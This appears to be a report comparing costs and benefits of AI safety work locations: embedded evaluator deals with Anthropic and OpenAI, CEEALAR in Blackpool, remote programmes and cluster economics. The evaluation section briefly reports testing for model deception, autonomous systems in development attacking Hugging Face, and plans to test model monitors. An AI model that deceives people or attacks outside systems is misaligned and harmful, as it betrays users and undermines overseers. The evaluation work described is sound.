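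| Route | Typical use | Main cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| US J-1 | Fellowships and exchanges | Needs an approved sponsor; some holders must go home for two years |
| US H-1B | Permanent posts | $100,000 for most hires from abroad, under the 2025 order |
| US L-1 | Transfers from a foreign office | At least a year's work abroad for the same employer |
| UK Skilled Worker | Permanent posts | About £5,800 for three years at a charity |
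| UK Government Authorised Exchange | Short programmes | Needs an approved scheme |

Visa costs can outweigh rent for a nonprofit that recruits internationally, but they matter little to one that hires mainly Americans. Such an employer may find it harder to hire in London than in the Bay Area.

### Testing models from outside the companies

Access to AI companies is one of the main arguments for an office in San Francisco or London, but for several years outside researchers tested new models without working full time in the companies' buildings. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given independent groups early versions of its models before release. They tested, among other things, whether GPT-5 would deceive people and how long it could work unaided. Apollo's main office was in London when it did joint research with OpenAI on preventing deceptive behaviour.

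Several evaluators now argue that this kind of access isn't enough. In 2026, autonomous systems that OpenAI was developing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose so early in development that testing the finished model couldn't have caught it, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo added that some of the worst risks may come from models a company is using internally, and that the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider who receives only a model can't inspect.

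GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a related argument about security, that an evaluator who works inside a company can see more sensitive material under tighter controls than one who works elsewhere. Because a company may refuse to let certain material leave its systems, this is a much stronger reason to be nearby than the hope of useful informal conversations.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

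In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The six have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's French report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), also says the company opened its premises to them.

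OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols. The four arrangements differ considerably:

- Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will work on site for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI will supply devices, compute and temporary workspace, but no payment.
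- Apollo will have six people working "within OpenAI" for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR plans to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test the systems that monitor models.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will embed researchers to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, which made the arrangement look to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, like contract work.

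Both companies also have London offices, so on-site work could be done there instead of in San Francisco. Transluce's terms don't specify a city. If METR's staff work at Anthropic's headquarters, they can commute from Berkeley, whereas a team in Houston or Blackpool would be too far away to commute.

### How much a desk inside a company is worth

Working in a company's office doesn't give outside researchers the access an employee has. Transluce says its access is not comparable. It will see select evaluations and a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed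 to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Apollo's agreement also restricts casual conversation. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules remove much of the usual benefit of sharing a building. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

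In its first report from inside Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers elsewhere can read the conclusions, but only people with access can check them against that evidence.

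These arrangements are a good reason for an evaluator to have some staff near an AI company, but a much weaker reason for a team that studies published models or works on theory to pay for an expensive office. Even an evaluator may need only temporary housing. If a six-person team went from London to San Francisco for four months, rent at Zumper's median of $4,410 a month per person would cost about $106,000, and return flights at $2,000 each would bring the total to about $118,000. A nonprofit might save almost as much, $107,000 a year, by employing one researcher in Houston instead of San Francisco.

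Visas could still make the plan unworkable. British citizens can visit the United States without a visa for up to 90 days, which is shorter than Apollo's four months, and visitors generally can't do hands-on work for an American organisation. GovAI also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. If companies adopt that, evaluators will need staff who live within reach of the building all year, rather than staff who visit occasionally from a cheaper city.

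## CEEALAR: low-cost living and working space in Blackpool

A researcher who doesn't need a desk inside an AI company can live somewhere much cheaper than London or San Francisco. The clearest attempt at this is the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), which gives about 20 people at a time a bedroom, food and somewhere to work in Blackpool. (EA stands for effective altruism, and CEEALAR was called the EA Hotel until 2020.) Residents study, do research or start projects. In 2023, between a third and a half of them were working on AI safety.

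### From £475 a month to £1,125

Greg Colbourn bought a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool in 2018 for £130,000, or about £7,650 a bedroom. A rent that gave the owner a 7% return on that price came to £45 a month per room. Colbourn estimated the total cost at about £5,700 a year per person, or £475 a month, including rent, bills, vegan meals, staff and £30 a week in pocket money. Residents could stay free for up to two years, and staff would do the cooking, cleaning and laundry.

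Colbourn compared this with supporting someone frugal in London on £15,000 a year. On those figures, the Londoner has to get 2.6 times as much done to be equally good value. Colbourn estimated the multiple at about four, because hotel residents would also save an hour or two of chores a day.

The cost has risen a good deal since then. In November 2023 it was £12,500 a month, or £625 for each of 20 residents, according to CEEALAR's *How The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research would use additional funding*. The Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTRE FOR ENABLING EA LEARNING & RESEARCH* shows spending above that rate for the year that had just ended. CEEALAR converted its attics into studies that year, which may explain some of the difference.

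The cost also depends on the number of residents. CEEALAR's *Applications open*, from February 2024, gives a typical range of 12 to 20, so the table also shows the cost at 15.

| Basis | Total for a year | Monthly cost, 20 residents | Monthly cost, 15 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEEALAR's estimate, November 2023 | £150,000 | £625 | £833 |
| Actual spending, year to October 2023 | £196,160 | £817 | £1,090 |
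| Actual spending, year to October 2024 | £165,580 | £690 | £920 |
| Budget for 2026 | £270,000 | £1,125 | £1,500 |

British prices rose by roughly a third between 2018 and late 2025, which would take the original £475 to about £630. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from running the place more professionally. Colbourn led it part-time and unpaid until 2025, when CEEALAR hired Attila Ujvari as a full-time, paid director. The 2026 budget also includes new programmes and more space, though residents now take turns cooking dinner.

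CEEALAR's published budget figures are inconsistent. Its late 2025 appeal gave the funding gap for 2026 as £330,000 and called this about 90% of its projected budget, but £330,000 is 122% of the £270,000 annual budget. If the 90% is right, the full budget was about £367,000, or £1,530 a month for each of 20 residents. Adding £30,000 for urgent roof repairs doesn't explain the difference. This is a guess, but the gap may include reserves, because CEEALAR wanted to extend its runway from about 4 months to at least 18, and another 14 months at £22,500 a month would take £315,000.

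### A room instead of a salary

At £1,125 a month, a year in Blackpool costs about $17,600, including a bedroom. A San Francisco nonprofit spends $20,000 a year on one person's desk and meals alone. Adding a one-bedroom flat at Berkeley's median rent brings the American total to about $43,000, almost two and a half times the Blackpool cost. This comparison slightly overstates Blackpool's advantage, because residents there share a kitchen and sometimes a bedroom.

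In 2024, CEEALAR put its cost at just under $1,000 a month per resident, compared with an average of $5,500 a month for an independent researcher with a grant from EA Funds, a group of charitable funds. By those figures, a donor could support five or six residents for the price of one grantee.

A researcher who receives $5,500 a month can use it to pay tax, save, keep a flat or support a child, whereas a CEEALAR resident gets a room and dinner. Some residents also get money for other living costs, depending on their need and how important CEEALAR thinks their project is. CEEALAR's arrangement suits a recent graduate with few belongings, but for a mid-career engineer with a mortgage, a free room in Blackpool replaces very little of a salary.

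CEEALAR now expects residents to pay if they can. In April 2026, it asked them for between nothing and £900 a month on a sliding scale, and visitors who aren't on a grant pay at least £30 a night. In late 2025, only 16% of its funding came from non-institutional sources, a share it hoped to raise to 30%.

### What residents say they gained

CEEALAR reported 66 grantees in 2025 by the time of its appeal, 36% more than the year before. If they shared 20 places, the average stay was three to four months, or around £4,000 a person at the 2026 cost. CEEALAR also reported that residents were 106% more productive than they would have been elsewhere, and that 89% thought a stay did more good than attending an Effective Altruism Global conference. The second comparison is weak because the conference lasts only a weekend.

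CEEALAR doesn't explain how it calculated the 106%, but it presumably comes from residents' own estimates. Every guest has to complete a survey, the *End of Stay Report*, before leaving. Its opening page asks for honest answers, but also says that they provide "the evidence we need to secure continued support". Guests who have just had several months of cheap housing, and are still living with the staff, have good reason to be generous.

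Even honest residents have to guess what would have happened otherwise. Suppose someone would have split the week evenly between a bar job and research. In Blackpool they can spend the whole week on research, so their output doubles. That benefit is real and matches the reported figure quite well, but a grant of the same size in another cheap town would have had the same effect. The survey would need to separate extra hours from better work per hour to show much about the effect of living with other researchers.

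The record of what people did afterwards is more useful, though patchy. In 2023 a prospective donor asked for CEEALAR's success rate in the comments on Colbourn's fundraising page, *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*. The operations manager apologised for the lack of data, which he blamed on covid and staff turnover. He roughly estimated that of about 200 past guests CEEALAR knew something about, at least half were still working on effective altruist causes, and at least a third of those could not have done so without CEEALAR. He also estimated that about ten guests had high-impact jobs, such as engineering at DeepMind.

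Those estimates imply that CEEALAR brought in about 33 people who would otherwise have done something else. Its spending averaged £180,000 a year in the three years to October 2023. At that rate, five years would cost £900,000, or about £27,000 for each of the 33. This would be a good price if the staff's guess were accurate, but nobody outside CEEALAR has checked it, and not all of the 33 work on AI safety.

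CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023* reports an alumni survey in which 80% of respondents were working in effective altruism, most of them on AI safety. People who have drifted away are less likely to answer such a survey. On its website, CEEALAR also claims more than six organisations and 100 long-term projects, and lists career moves such as one from data scientist to research engineer at the British AI institute. It doesn't give the number of residents who made no such move.

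The best example is ML4Good, which runs intensive AI safety bootcamps. The bootcamps began in France, but the two organisers of the British branch met at CEEALAR. They had worked in banking and technology, had been involved in effective altruism only as volunteers, and won a grant in October 2023 to launch the project. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as an independent organisation, with an 18-month grant to run 18 bootcamps. Shared offices in expensive cities are supposed to help people from different industries meet and start projects together, as these two did in Blackpool.

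Credit is harder to assign for Hoagy Cunningham, whom CEEALAR counts among its successes. CEEALAR thinks Cunningham would probably have taken a corporate job otherwise. LISA also tells Cunningham's story, in which work at its first office led to an offer from Anthropic. Both places may have been necessary, but a funder who adds up their claims will count the same career twice.

### Few senior researchers nearby

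Blackpool is three to four hours from London by train, so a senior researcher who visits for an afternoon loses a whole working day. The operations manager replied that many guests come from places much further from London and Oxford than Blackpool is. That is a fair answer for guests from countries with no AI safety organisations, but less so for those who could have got into a London programme.

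According to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, fellows work with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, and have a desk and meals at LISA. They receive a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 for accommodation plus travel support, and at least £2,500 for compute. Excluding the desk, this comes to at least £5,100 to £6,000 a month, about five times the cost of a place at CEEALAR.

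So a month at Pivotal has to be worth roughly five months in Blackpool to justify its cost. It could be for a beginner, who can easily spend five months alone on a question that an experienced mentor would have dismissed in the first week. About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months, although careful selection may explain part of that. Someone who already knows what to work on and mainly needs time to finish gets much less from a mentor and should probably choose Blackpool.

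CEEALAR argues that its staff make up for some of this by seeing residents every day. A funder who gives a researcher a year's grant may hear nothing until the final report, whereas CEEALAR first offers a six-week stay, then extensions of up to three months, to a maximum of a year. Staff can notice when someone stops working, but judging whether a resident's idea about AI alignment is any good takes a specialist, so CEEALAR's plans for 2026 included mentors from partner organisations.

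### Why a cheap place kept running out of money

The EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, an index of posts, lists nine numbered fundraisers between December 2018 and November 2020, the fifth titled "Out of runway!" In 2023 CEEALAR failed to get funding from its largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and had less than four months of runway left. Donors kept it running, and its income in the year to October 2024 was £284,500, £119,000 more than it spent. A year later it again had about four months of runway. Its Manifund page had a goal of $150,000 and had raised $3,226, about a third of it from Austin Chen, who runs the site.

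Much of the difficulty comes from the people CEEALAR wants to help. It set out to support those whom other funders overlook because they lack credentials or a track record, or have ideas that don't fit an established category. A grantmaker who can't assess such people individually will find it no easier to assess a group of 20 living in a hotel. Their successes also tend to come years later, at another organisation, and CEEALAR lost touch with many former residents. Low cost doesn't help much with these problems, because a lower price doesn't show a doubtful funder that the work is useful.

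Distance affects donors too. Chen liked the idea but had never visited, and complained that Blackpool was too far for people from the Bay Area. By contrast, some of the staff of Constellation's main funder worked in its building.

Owning the building keeps the rent down, but it also means that CEEALAR has to pay for repairs. By late 2025 the original roof of the 19th-century hotel was at risk of collapse, and repairing it would cost £30,000, or 11% of the planned budget. The shortage of money also hurt staff. The operations manager wrote in 2023 that most of the serious failures had affected staff, and that burnout had been a recurring problem.

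### Open-ended stays or a structured programme

The original hotel had almost no structure. Colbourn liked its "slightly anarchic feel" and suggested a one-page progress report every three months. CEEALAR has gradually added structure, first with shorter stays and then with an AI safety season in the winter of 2024, announced in *AI Winter Season at EA Hotel*. For 2026 it planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people and two one- to two-week hackathons, and it asked readers of its appeal how structured it should become.

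One reader thought that prioritising programmes would lose what made CEEALAR valuable. The reader argued that there were already plenty of AI safety fellowships, but hardly anywhere that people could work "without constantly performing for funders", and that some ideas take months to produce results. If a place is cheap enough to run, the reader reasoned, it can be worth funding even if many residents achieve little, as long as a few do something important, so CEEALAR should keep costs down and take more people. Sasha Cooper, a former trustee, agreed that giving up open-ended stays would lose much of the benefit, but accepted that CEEALAR might have to do what funders would support in order to stay open.

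More structure might help residents and attract donors. People changing careers often need deadlines and someone to ask, and CEEALAR said that some residents drift without them. It also admitted that subsidised housing for self-directed people is a vague offer to donors, whereas a fellowship with a curriculum and tracked outcomes gives them something definite to fund. A commenter, apparently Ryan Kidd of MATS, saw room for programmes that take people who narrowly miss MATS's high bar, and offered to help with one in Blackpool.

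CEEALAR could probably run a fellowship and keep its ordinary residencies. Fifteen fellows staying for three months would fill most of the beds during that time, but would use only 45 of the year's 240 resident-months, or 19%. Finding good mentors is the harder problem. Without them, a fellowship would take away some of the residents' freedom and bring little benefit beyond a clearer funding application.

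### During 2026

In November 2025 CEEALAR had four months of runway, enough to last until about March, but it was still taking applications in April, so it must have raised money or cut its spending. By then it was also delaying some decisions until eight weeks before arrival so that it could form groups of residents who would work well together. *Grantee Residency*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, still advertised places in May, with 15 to 20 residents. In June the charity had the same three trustees as in 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees CENTRE FOR ENABLING EA LEARNING & RESEARCH*.

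The April terms mention optional activities but no three-month fellowship. There seems to be no public account of whether the fellowship ran, whether CEEALAR closed its funding gap, or whether the hotel has a new roof.

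## Remote research teams and programmes

Remote programmes save money by letting people do research from wherever they already live. AI Safety Camp, the oldest of those described here, began in 2018 with ten-day in-person camps. It went online in 2020 because of covid and has since held only one more camp in person. The online version lasts about three months, and people take part alongside a degree or a job. AI Safety Camp once told prospective project leads that CEEALAR's hotel in Blackpool, which offered cheap housing, was very likely to accept them, and that they could favour team members willing to join them there.

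### How a team forms

People who want to lead an AI Safety Camp project apply in September, according to the camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024). The organisers spend October helping them improve their proposals. In November other people apply to join the accepted projects they like, and in December the project leads interview applicants and pick their teams. The teams work from mid-January to mid-April.

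A project lead at AI Safety Camp needs some research experience, but one year of a PhD or a previous safety programme is enough. For 2026, the camp guaranteed every lead who applied on time at least one call about their proposal, and judged the version written after that feedback. Leads had to work on the project for at least ten hours a week and guide the rest of the team.

The organisers therefore do most of their supervising before a project starts, so two of them could run the 2024 AI Safety Camp for 159 people. Their bottleneck was giving feedback on every proposal. For the 2026 camp, one organiser reviewed 31 research proposals and accepted 19, according to the camp's donation page.

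In a funding appeal, AI Safety Camp argued that this format avoids competing with other programmes for scarce mentors, because the camp looks for leads who might become well-known researchers later. The drawback is that a beginner may spend three months on a weak question chosen by someone only slightly more experienced. Chris Leong, a former participant and lead, wanted the organisers to filter projects more strictly for this reason. Linda Linsefors, then an organiser, replied on the camp's fundraising page that the organisers already required a sensible explanation of how each project would help.

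### What a camp costs in each form

The table uses AI Safety Camp's own statistics. The costs seem to leave out the organisers' pay, and the 2023 and 2024 headcounts leave out project leads.

| Camp | Participants | Cost per participant | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Canaria, 2018 | 20 | €579 | 4.75 |
| Near Prague, 2018 | 27 | €547 | 4.76 |
| Madrid, 2019 | 28 | €750 | 4.46 |
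| Online, 2020 | 24 | $465 | 3.83 |
| Online, 2021 | 22 | $463 | 4.16 |
| Online, early 2022 | 45 | $67 | 4.16 |
| Near Prague, late 2022 | 11 | About $2,000 | No survey |
| Online, 2023 | 65 | $383 | 3.88 |
| Online, 2024 | 122 | $770 | 4.05 |

The 2024 camp spent all but $160 of its $93,760 on stipends, which is the only reason it looks expensive. The two 2022 camps give the best comparison of in-person and online costs because they shared two organisers. The camp near Prague cost about $1,900 more per person than the online one. It might have cost less per person with more participants, since the 2018 camps cost under €600 per person.

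People were happier with the in-person camps, but the organisers changed the wording of the question in 2020, and ten days in Gran Canaria might please people whatever they achieve. The in-person camps also relied on remote work. The second began with seven weeks of online study in small groups, according to AI Safety Camp (2018). Remmelt Ellen, who has helped organise most of the camps, thinks the worst two were Madrid, when he was burned out, and the hurried switch online in 2020. Madrid scored lowest of the in-person camps and the 2020 switch scored lowest of the online ones, so good organisation probably matters as well as format.

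The online surveys also asked how likely participants were to contact one another for help. The average answer stayed between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5 for teammates, but for people in other teams it fell from 3.3 in 2020 to 2.5 in 2023 and 2024, as the camp grew. Participants evidently get to know their teammates online, but they make few of the wider contacts that a shared office is supposed to provide. The organisers didn't ask this at the earlier in-person camps, so nobody knows how much better those did.

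Organisers' pay makes up most of the cost of an online camp. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for $126,000 to cover salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute. Another $54,000 would let the organisers plan further ahead and look for an extra colleague. If the camp matches the 2025 one, which had 31 leads and 156 team members, the basic budget comes to about $670 a person, without stipends. MATS spends an estimated $57,000 on each fellow in Berkeley, enough for about 85 places at the camp, but its fellows work full-time with well-known mentors.

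The camp has kept its costs down partly by underpaying its staff. After FTX collapsed, the camp froze $255,000 in case it had to return the money, and two organisers ran the 2024 camp as volunteers. For the 2026 camp, a $40,000 appeal plus leftover funds would have paid two people $30,500 each. Although the camp works remotely, its income has been no steadier than CEEALAR's. According to AI Safety Camp, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations during the latest appeal, and the amount left to match fell from $90,000 to $50,000. That suggests donors gave about $40,000.

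### What Arb Research found

AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, $10,000 to assess its effect. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, tried to estimate how many participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp. Their team looked up the careers of 101 people from the online camps of 2020 to 2022. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them first published on AI after the camp. The team then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

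Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp and got replies from 24, about a tenth of them. Four said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for no one else, the rate would be 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the rate at 5% to 10%.

They estimated that each new researcher would cost $12,000 to $30,000, assuming 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. But the lower figure assumes the small budget and that 5% of participants become researchers, while the higher one assumes the large budget and 10%. Including the other combinations widens the range to $6,000 to $60,000. Even $60,000 is close to the $53,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, was paying for a year of training.

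The assessment's weak point is its assumption about what participants would have done without the camp. All applicants were already interested in AI safety, and the assessment did not compare participants with similar people who didn't attend. It also didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research. Two Arb directors, one of whom co-wrote the assessment, had attended the camp, although Sam Holton, who carried out the investigation, was not named among its alumni.

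The organisers had hoped the evaluation would compare online with in-person camps, but the career tracking covered only online ones. A former participant said the camp's main benefit was the encouragement to start working on the problem, and guessed that this worked 20 times better in person. That is one person's impression, but if it works even five times better, the extra $1,900 for a camp in Prague would be good value for people who need that encouragement.

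Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to comparing the cost of producing a new researcher with the cost of funding an existing one. He thought the field lacked mentors more than money, and that MATS did much of its good by getting people into research sooner, which Arb's method doesn't count. Linsefors accepted that MATS fellows got more from the money than they would from plain grants, but was less sure how MATS compared with funding researchers in places cheaper than the Bay Area or London.

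### Where the camp's alumni went

By early 2025, AI Safety Camp knew of 43 jobs in AI safety that its alumni had taken and 10 organisations they had founded. Projects that began at the camps had won $1.4 million in grants. About 400 people had attended the first nine camps, or roughly nine or ten for each known job. The organisers don't count all of these jobs as successes, because they think jobs at OpenAI do more harm than good and worry about jobs at its competitors.

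A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* counted only eight papers on the organisers' list, and thought papers were a poor measure of whether the camp worked. AI Safety Camp (2025) describes the 2025 camp's results project by project, including papers, grants for further research and moves into full-time safety work.

Many of the most successful alumni now work in the expensive cities. Both co-founders of Apollo Research attended the camp, as did at least four other staff there. One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, said that the 2022 online camp got him into the field and that no other programme he knew of could have replaced it. Fabien Roger, whom Holton and Yagudin thought typical of the new researchers the camp produced, went to Redwood Research in Berkeley. The camp seems to be a cheap way to find such people, but it relies on employers in Berkeley and London to hire them.

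### SPAR

SPAR is a remote, part-time programme in which mentees join a project led by an experienced researcher. It is now much bigger than AI Safety Camp. In autumn 2025 it had 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries, according to the website of Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it. SPAR announced more than 130 projects for its spring 2026 round, on subjects including governance, security and, for the first time, biosecurity. For a later round it received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people (Kairos, 2026).

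SPAR lasts three months. Mentors choose to give between two and ten hours a week, and SPAR normally looks for mentors with as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Tristan Williams, who led a project at AI Safety Camp, thought he would have been too inexperienced to lead one at SPAR and was grateful that the camp had judged him mainly on his idea. Two of his team went on to focus on AI safety.

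SPAR doesn't publish its cost per mentee. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, who ran SPAR and other programmes. Even if all three had worked only on SPAR at $150,000 each, and had run two rounds a year the size of autumn 2025's, salaries would have come to about $730 per mentee, close to AI Safety Camp's $670.

This leaves out the mentors' time. Over 13 weeks, a mentor spends 26 to 130 hours on a project. For a researcher on $350,000 a year, that time is worth about $4,600 to $23,000, or $1,500 to $7,500 for each of three mentees. Mentors get some research help in return, but beginners take up time that the mentor could have spent doing the work alone. SPAR's mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Redwood and the UK AI Security Institute, so employers in the expensive cities may be paying for much of this remote programme.

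Kairos reports that SPAR has supported over 800 people and produced more than 50 publications. With about four mentees per project, that is roughly one publication for every four projects. Kairos has also found around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, out of more than 1,000 it had trained by then. That rate of around 8% is similar to Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp, but the two aren't directly comparable. Kairos's figure also covers its workshops and support for university groups, and includes people who might have got those jobs anyway, though Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large share of them.

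Kairos now plans to spend more on SPAR, both on compute and on research managers for newer mentors and their mentees. The managers' salaries would be $130,000 to $190,000, according to Kairos' *SPAR Research Manager*. If each manager looked after 50 mentees in each of two rounds a year, this closer supervision would add about $1,600 per mentee even without office space, more than twice the earlier estimate for all staff.

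Kairos is also doing more in person. After taking over a series of student workshops, it concluded that short residential events were the best way it knew to get people who had already heard of AI safety to work on it full-time. It planned six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. A remote programme can find hundreds of candidates cheaply, and a few days together may then persuade the best of them to change career.

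There are also cheaper ways to combine remote and in-person work. Students on TARA, a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne, meet in their own city and have an online teaching assistant. The course cost A$899 per participant, according to *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, but that excludes the cost of the organisers' time, as they were volunteers or had other grants.

### How a remote employer sets pay

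Kairos describes its own team as remote-first too, with a "center of gravity in the Bay Area". The team meets for three retreats a year. It had grown to 12 people when Kairos announced a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2026, and it aimed to reach 18 by the end of the year. Its employees run programmes, so their experience may not apply to researchers who need to work through an experiment together.

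Kairos is unusually clear about how its pay varies by location. It offers senior staff $140,000 to $195,000, or up to $270,000 in the Bay Area, and generalists $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 there. The top of each range is 38% higher in the Bay Area. Staff in London, Washington, Boston and New York also get more than the basic rate. An earlier advert mentioned a possible cost-of-living adjustment for staff in other countries.

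This table compares two senior employees at the top of their ranges. It uses the earlier estimate for a San Francisco desk and meals, and assumes the remote employee has a $400-a-month desk elsewhere and spends $2,000 on travel to each retreat.

| Yearly cost | Bay Area | Remote, elsewhere in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $270,000 | $195,000 |
| Payroll tax | $15,400 | $14,300 |
| Desk, and meals in San Francisco | $20,000 | $4,800 |
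| Travel to three retreats | None | $6,000 |
| Total | $305,400 | $220,100 |

The employee in the Bay Area has to be about 39% more productive to justify the extra $85,300, nearly all of which is pay.

AI companies do less of their research remotely. Anthropic (2026) says most of its full-time research roles require people to move to San Francisco. Its new residency for senior people from other technical fields lasts six weeks to six months and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic prefers residents to come to San Francisco but may let them work remotely, especially on shorter placements.

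### Costs that come with distance

A nonprofit can legally employ someone abroad by setting up a local branch, which is rarely worthwhile for one person, or by using an employer of record, a company that employs the person on its behalf and handles tax and benefits. At an assumed $600 a month, an employer of record costs $7,200 a year on top of local payroll taxes. The $100,000 H-1B fee, while it applies, equals almost 14 years of these charges. Hiring the person as a contractor is cheaper, but the authorities may later decide that the person was really an employee and demand unpaid tax.

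Time zones limit how far a team can spread. Kairos' *Head of SPAR* states a preference for someone who can attend meetings during the working day on the American east coast. Noon there is 9 a.m. in San Francisco and 5 p.m. in London, which suits both, but 10.30 p.m. in India in winter. Time zones are less of a problem for AI Safety Camp, because each lead can choose a team that is awake at similar hours.

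Security matters mainly for work on unreleased models or dangerous capabilities. A remote employee may need a locked-down laptop and a private room. Anthropic's residents will work with its frontier models, so the company is evidently open to some such work being done remotely.

Beginners are the hardest to supervise remotely because they often don't know that they are stuck. Participants in AI Safety Camp's online editions rated their satisfaction with their own productivity at only 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5. In 2024, 108 of the camp's 122 team members finished, a loss of 11%. ARENA lost only one of 27 people from its 2026 course at LISA, but that course is full-time and lasts just five weeks, so participants have fewer chances to drop out. To make up for the distance, some online teams held intensive coworking sprints in 2023, and all teams presented their results at a closing online weekend,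 according to AI Safety Camp.

### Visiting a shared office

Remote staff can use the shared offices in expensive cities. Kairos offers its employees desks in San Francisco, Berkeley, London or Boston, and pays for their food if they work from an AI safety office there. Employees elsewhere can have a desk in an ordinary coworking space. Other remote researchers can use FAR Labs' free four-week visits or LISA's visiting membership.

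Two four-week visits to Berkeley a year would cost a remote researcher's budget $11,000, assuming $2,000 for each return trip and $3,500 for each month's furnished room. That is about an eighth of what Kairos would save by employing a senior person outside the Bay Area. The figure is this low because desks are free, which depends on donors and full-time members continuing to pay for the office during the other 44 weeks.

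## What studies of distance between colleagues have found

A remote researcher who spends eight weeks a year in Berkeley gets some of what a resident gets, but nobody in AI safety has measured how much. Economists have measured similar effects among inventors, scientists, start-ups and office workers. Their results bear on three decisions that people often treat as one: which city to work in, whether to share a building with other organisations, and how many days a week to come in. Evidence that a city helps doesn't show that a shared office does, because a team can rent its own office in San Francisco and rarely meet anyone outside it, or share a building with other organisations in Blackpool.

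For comparison with these results, if the nonprofit would pay less in Houston, a researcher in San Francisco has to produce about 19% to 38% more than the same person would in Houston to break even on the extra cost, excluding compute.

### Inventors in large technology clusters

The best-known estimate of how a city affects inventors' productivity comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021). Moretti tracked the patents filed by about 110,000 American inventors between 1971 and 2007. Inventors filed about 0.07% more patents a year for every 1% increase in the size of their cluster, defined as all the inventors in one field in one city, such as Seattle's computer scientists. An inventor in a cluster ten times as large would therefore file about 17% more.

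This could happen even if clusters don't make inventors more productive. Inventors whose careers are taking off may move to big clusters, or a local subsidy may both attract inventors and raise their output. To rule out these explanations, Moretti used an event study to check whether inventors' output rose only after they changed city. He also used an instrumental variable, predicting each cluster's growth from changes in the number of inventors elsewhere, to isolate changes that came from outside the city.

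Wiebe (2026), a comment with the same title as Moretti's paper, showed that both tests contained errors. The event study didn't use the change in cluster size that came with each move, and a corrected version showed no effect. In the other test, a coding error made Moretti's program compare one city with another instead of comparing each city with its own previous year. With the error fixed, the result was no longer statistically significant.

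The correlation remains, but it may not be causal. The data may misrecord some moves, which could hide a real effect, so Wiebe doesn't claim to have shown that clusters are useless. In the post *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe lists ten problems with the paper and advises readers not to "update too much" on it.

Two of the smaller corrections also matter for a hub. In Wiebe's supplementary calculations, patents from a cluster ten times as large receive about 16% fewer citations each, which roughly cancels the 17% gain in the number of patents. But the link between cluster size and the number of patents is much stronger in the largest clusters than Moretti reported, and some of those clusters are in the Bay Area.

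Moretti also found that inventors at other firms in Rochester, New York, filed fewer patents after Kodak, the city's dominant employer, declined. This result isn't on Wiebe's list. However, a city loses more than inventors when its main employer collapses, so it is hard to say what caused the drop in patents.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's paper because the paper was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the funder's housing policy grants. Coefficient Giving therefore has good reason to know how uncertain the best-known estimate is.

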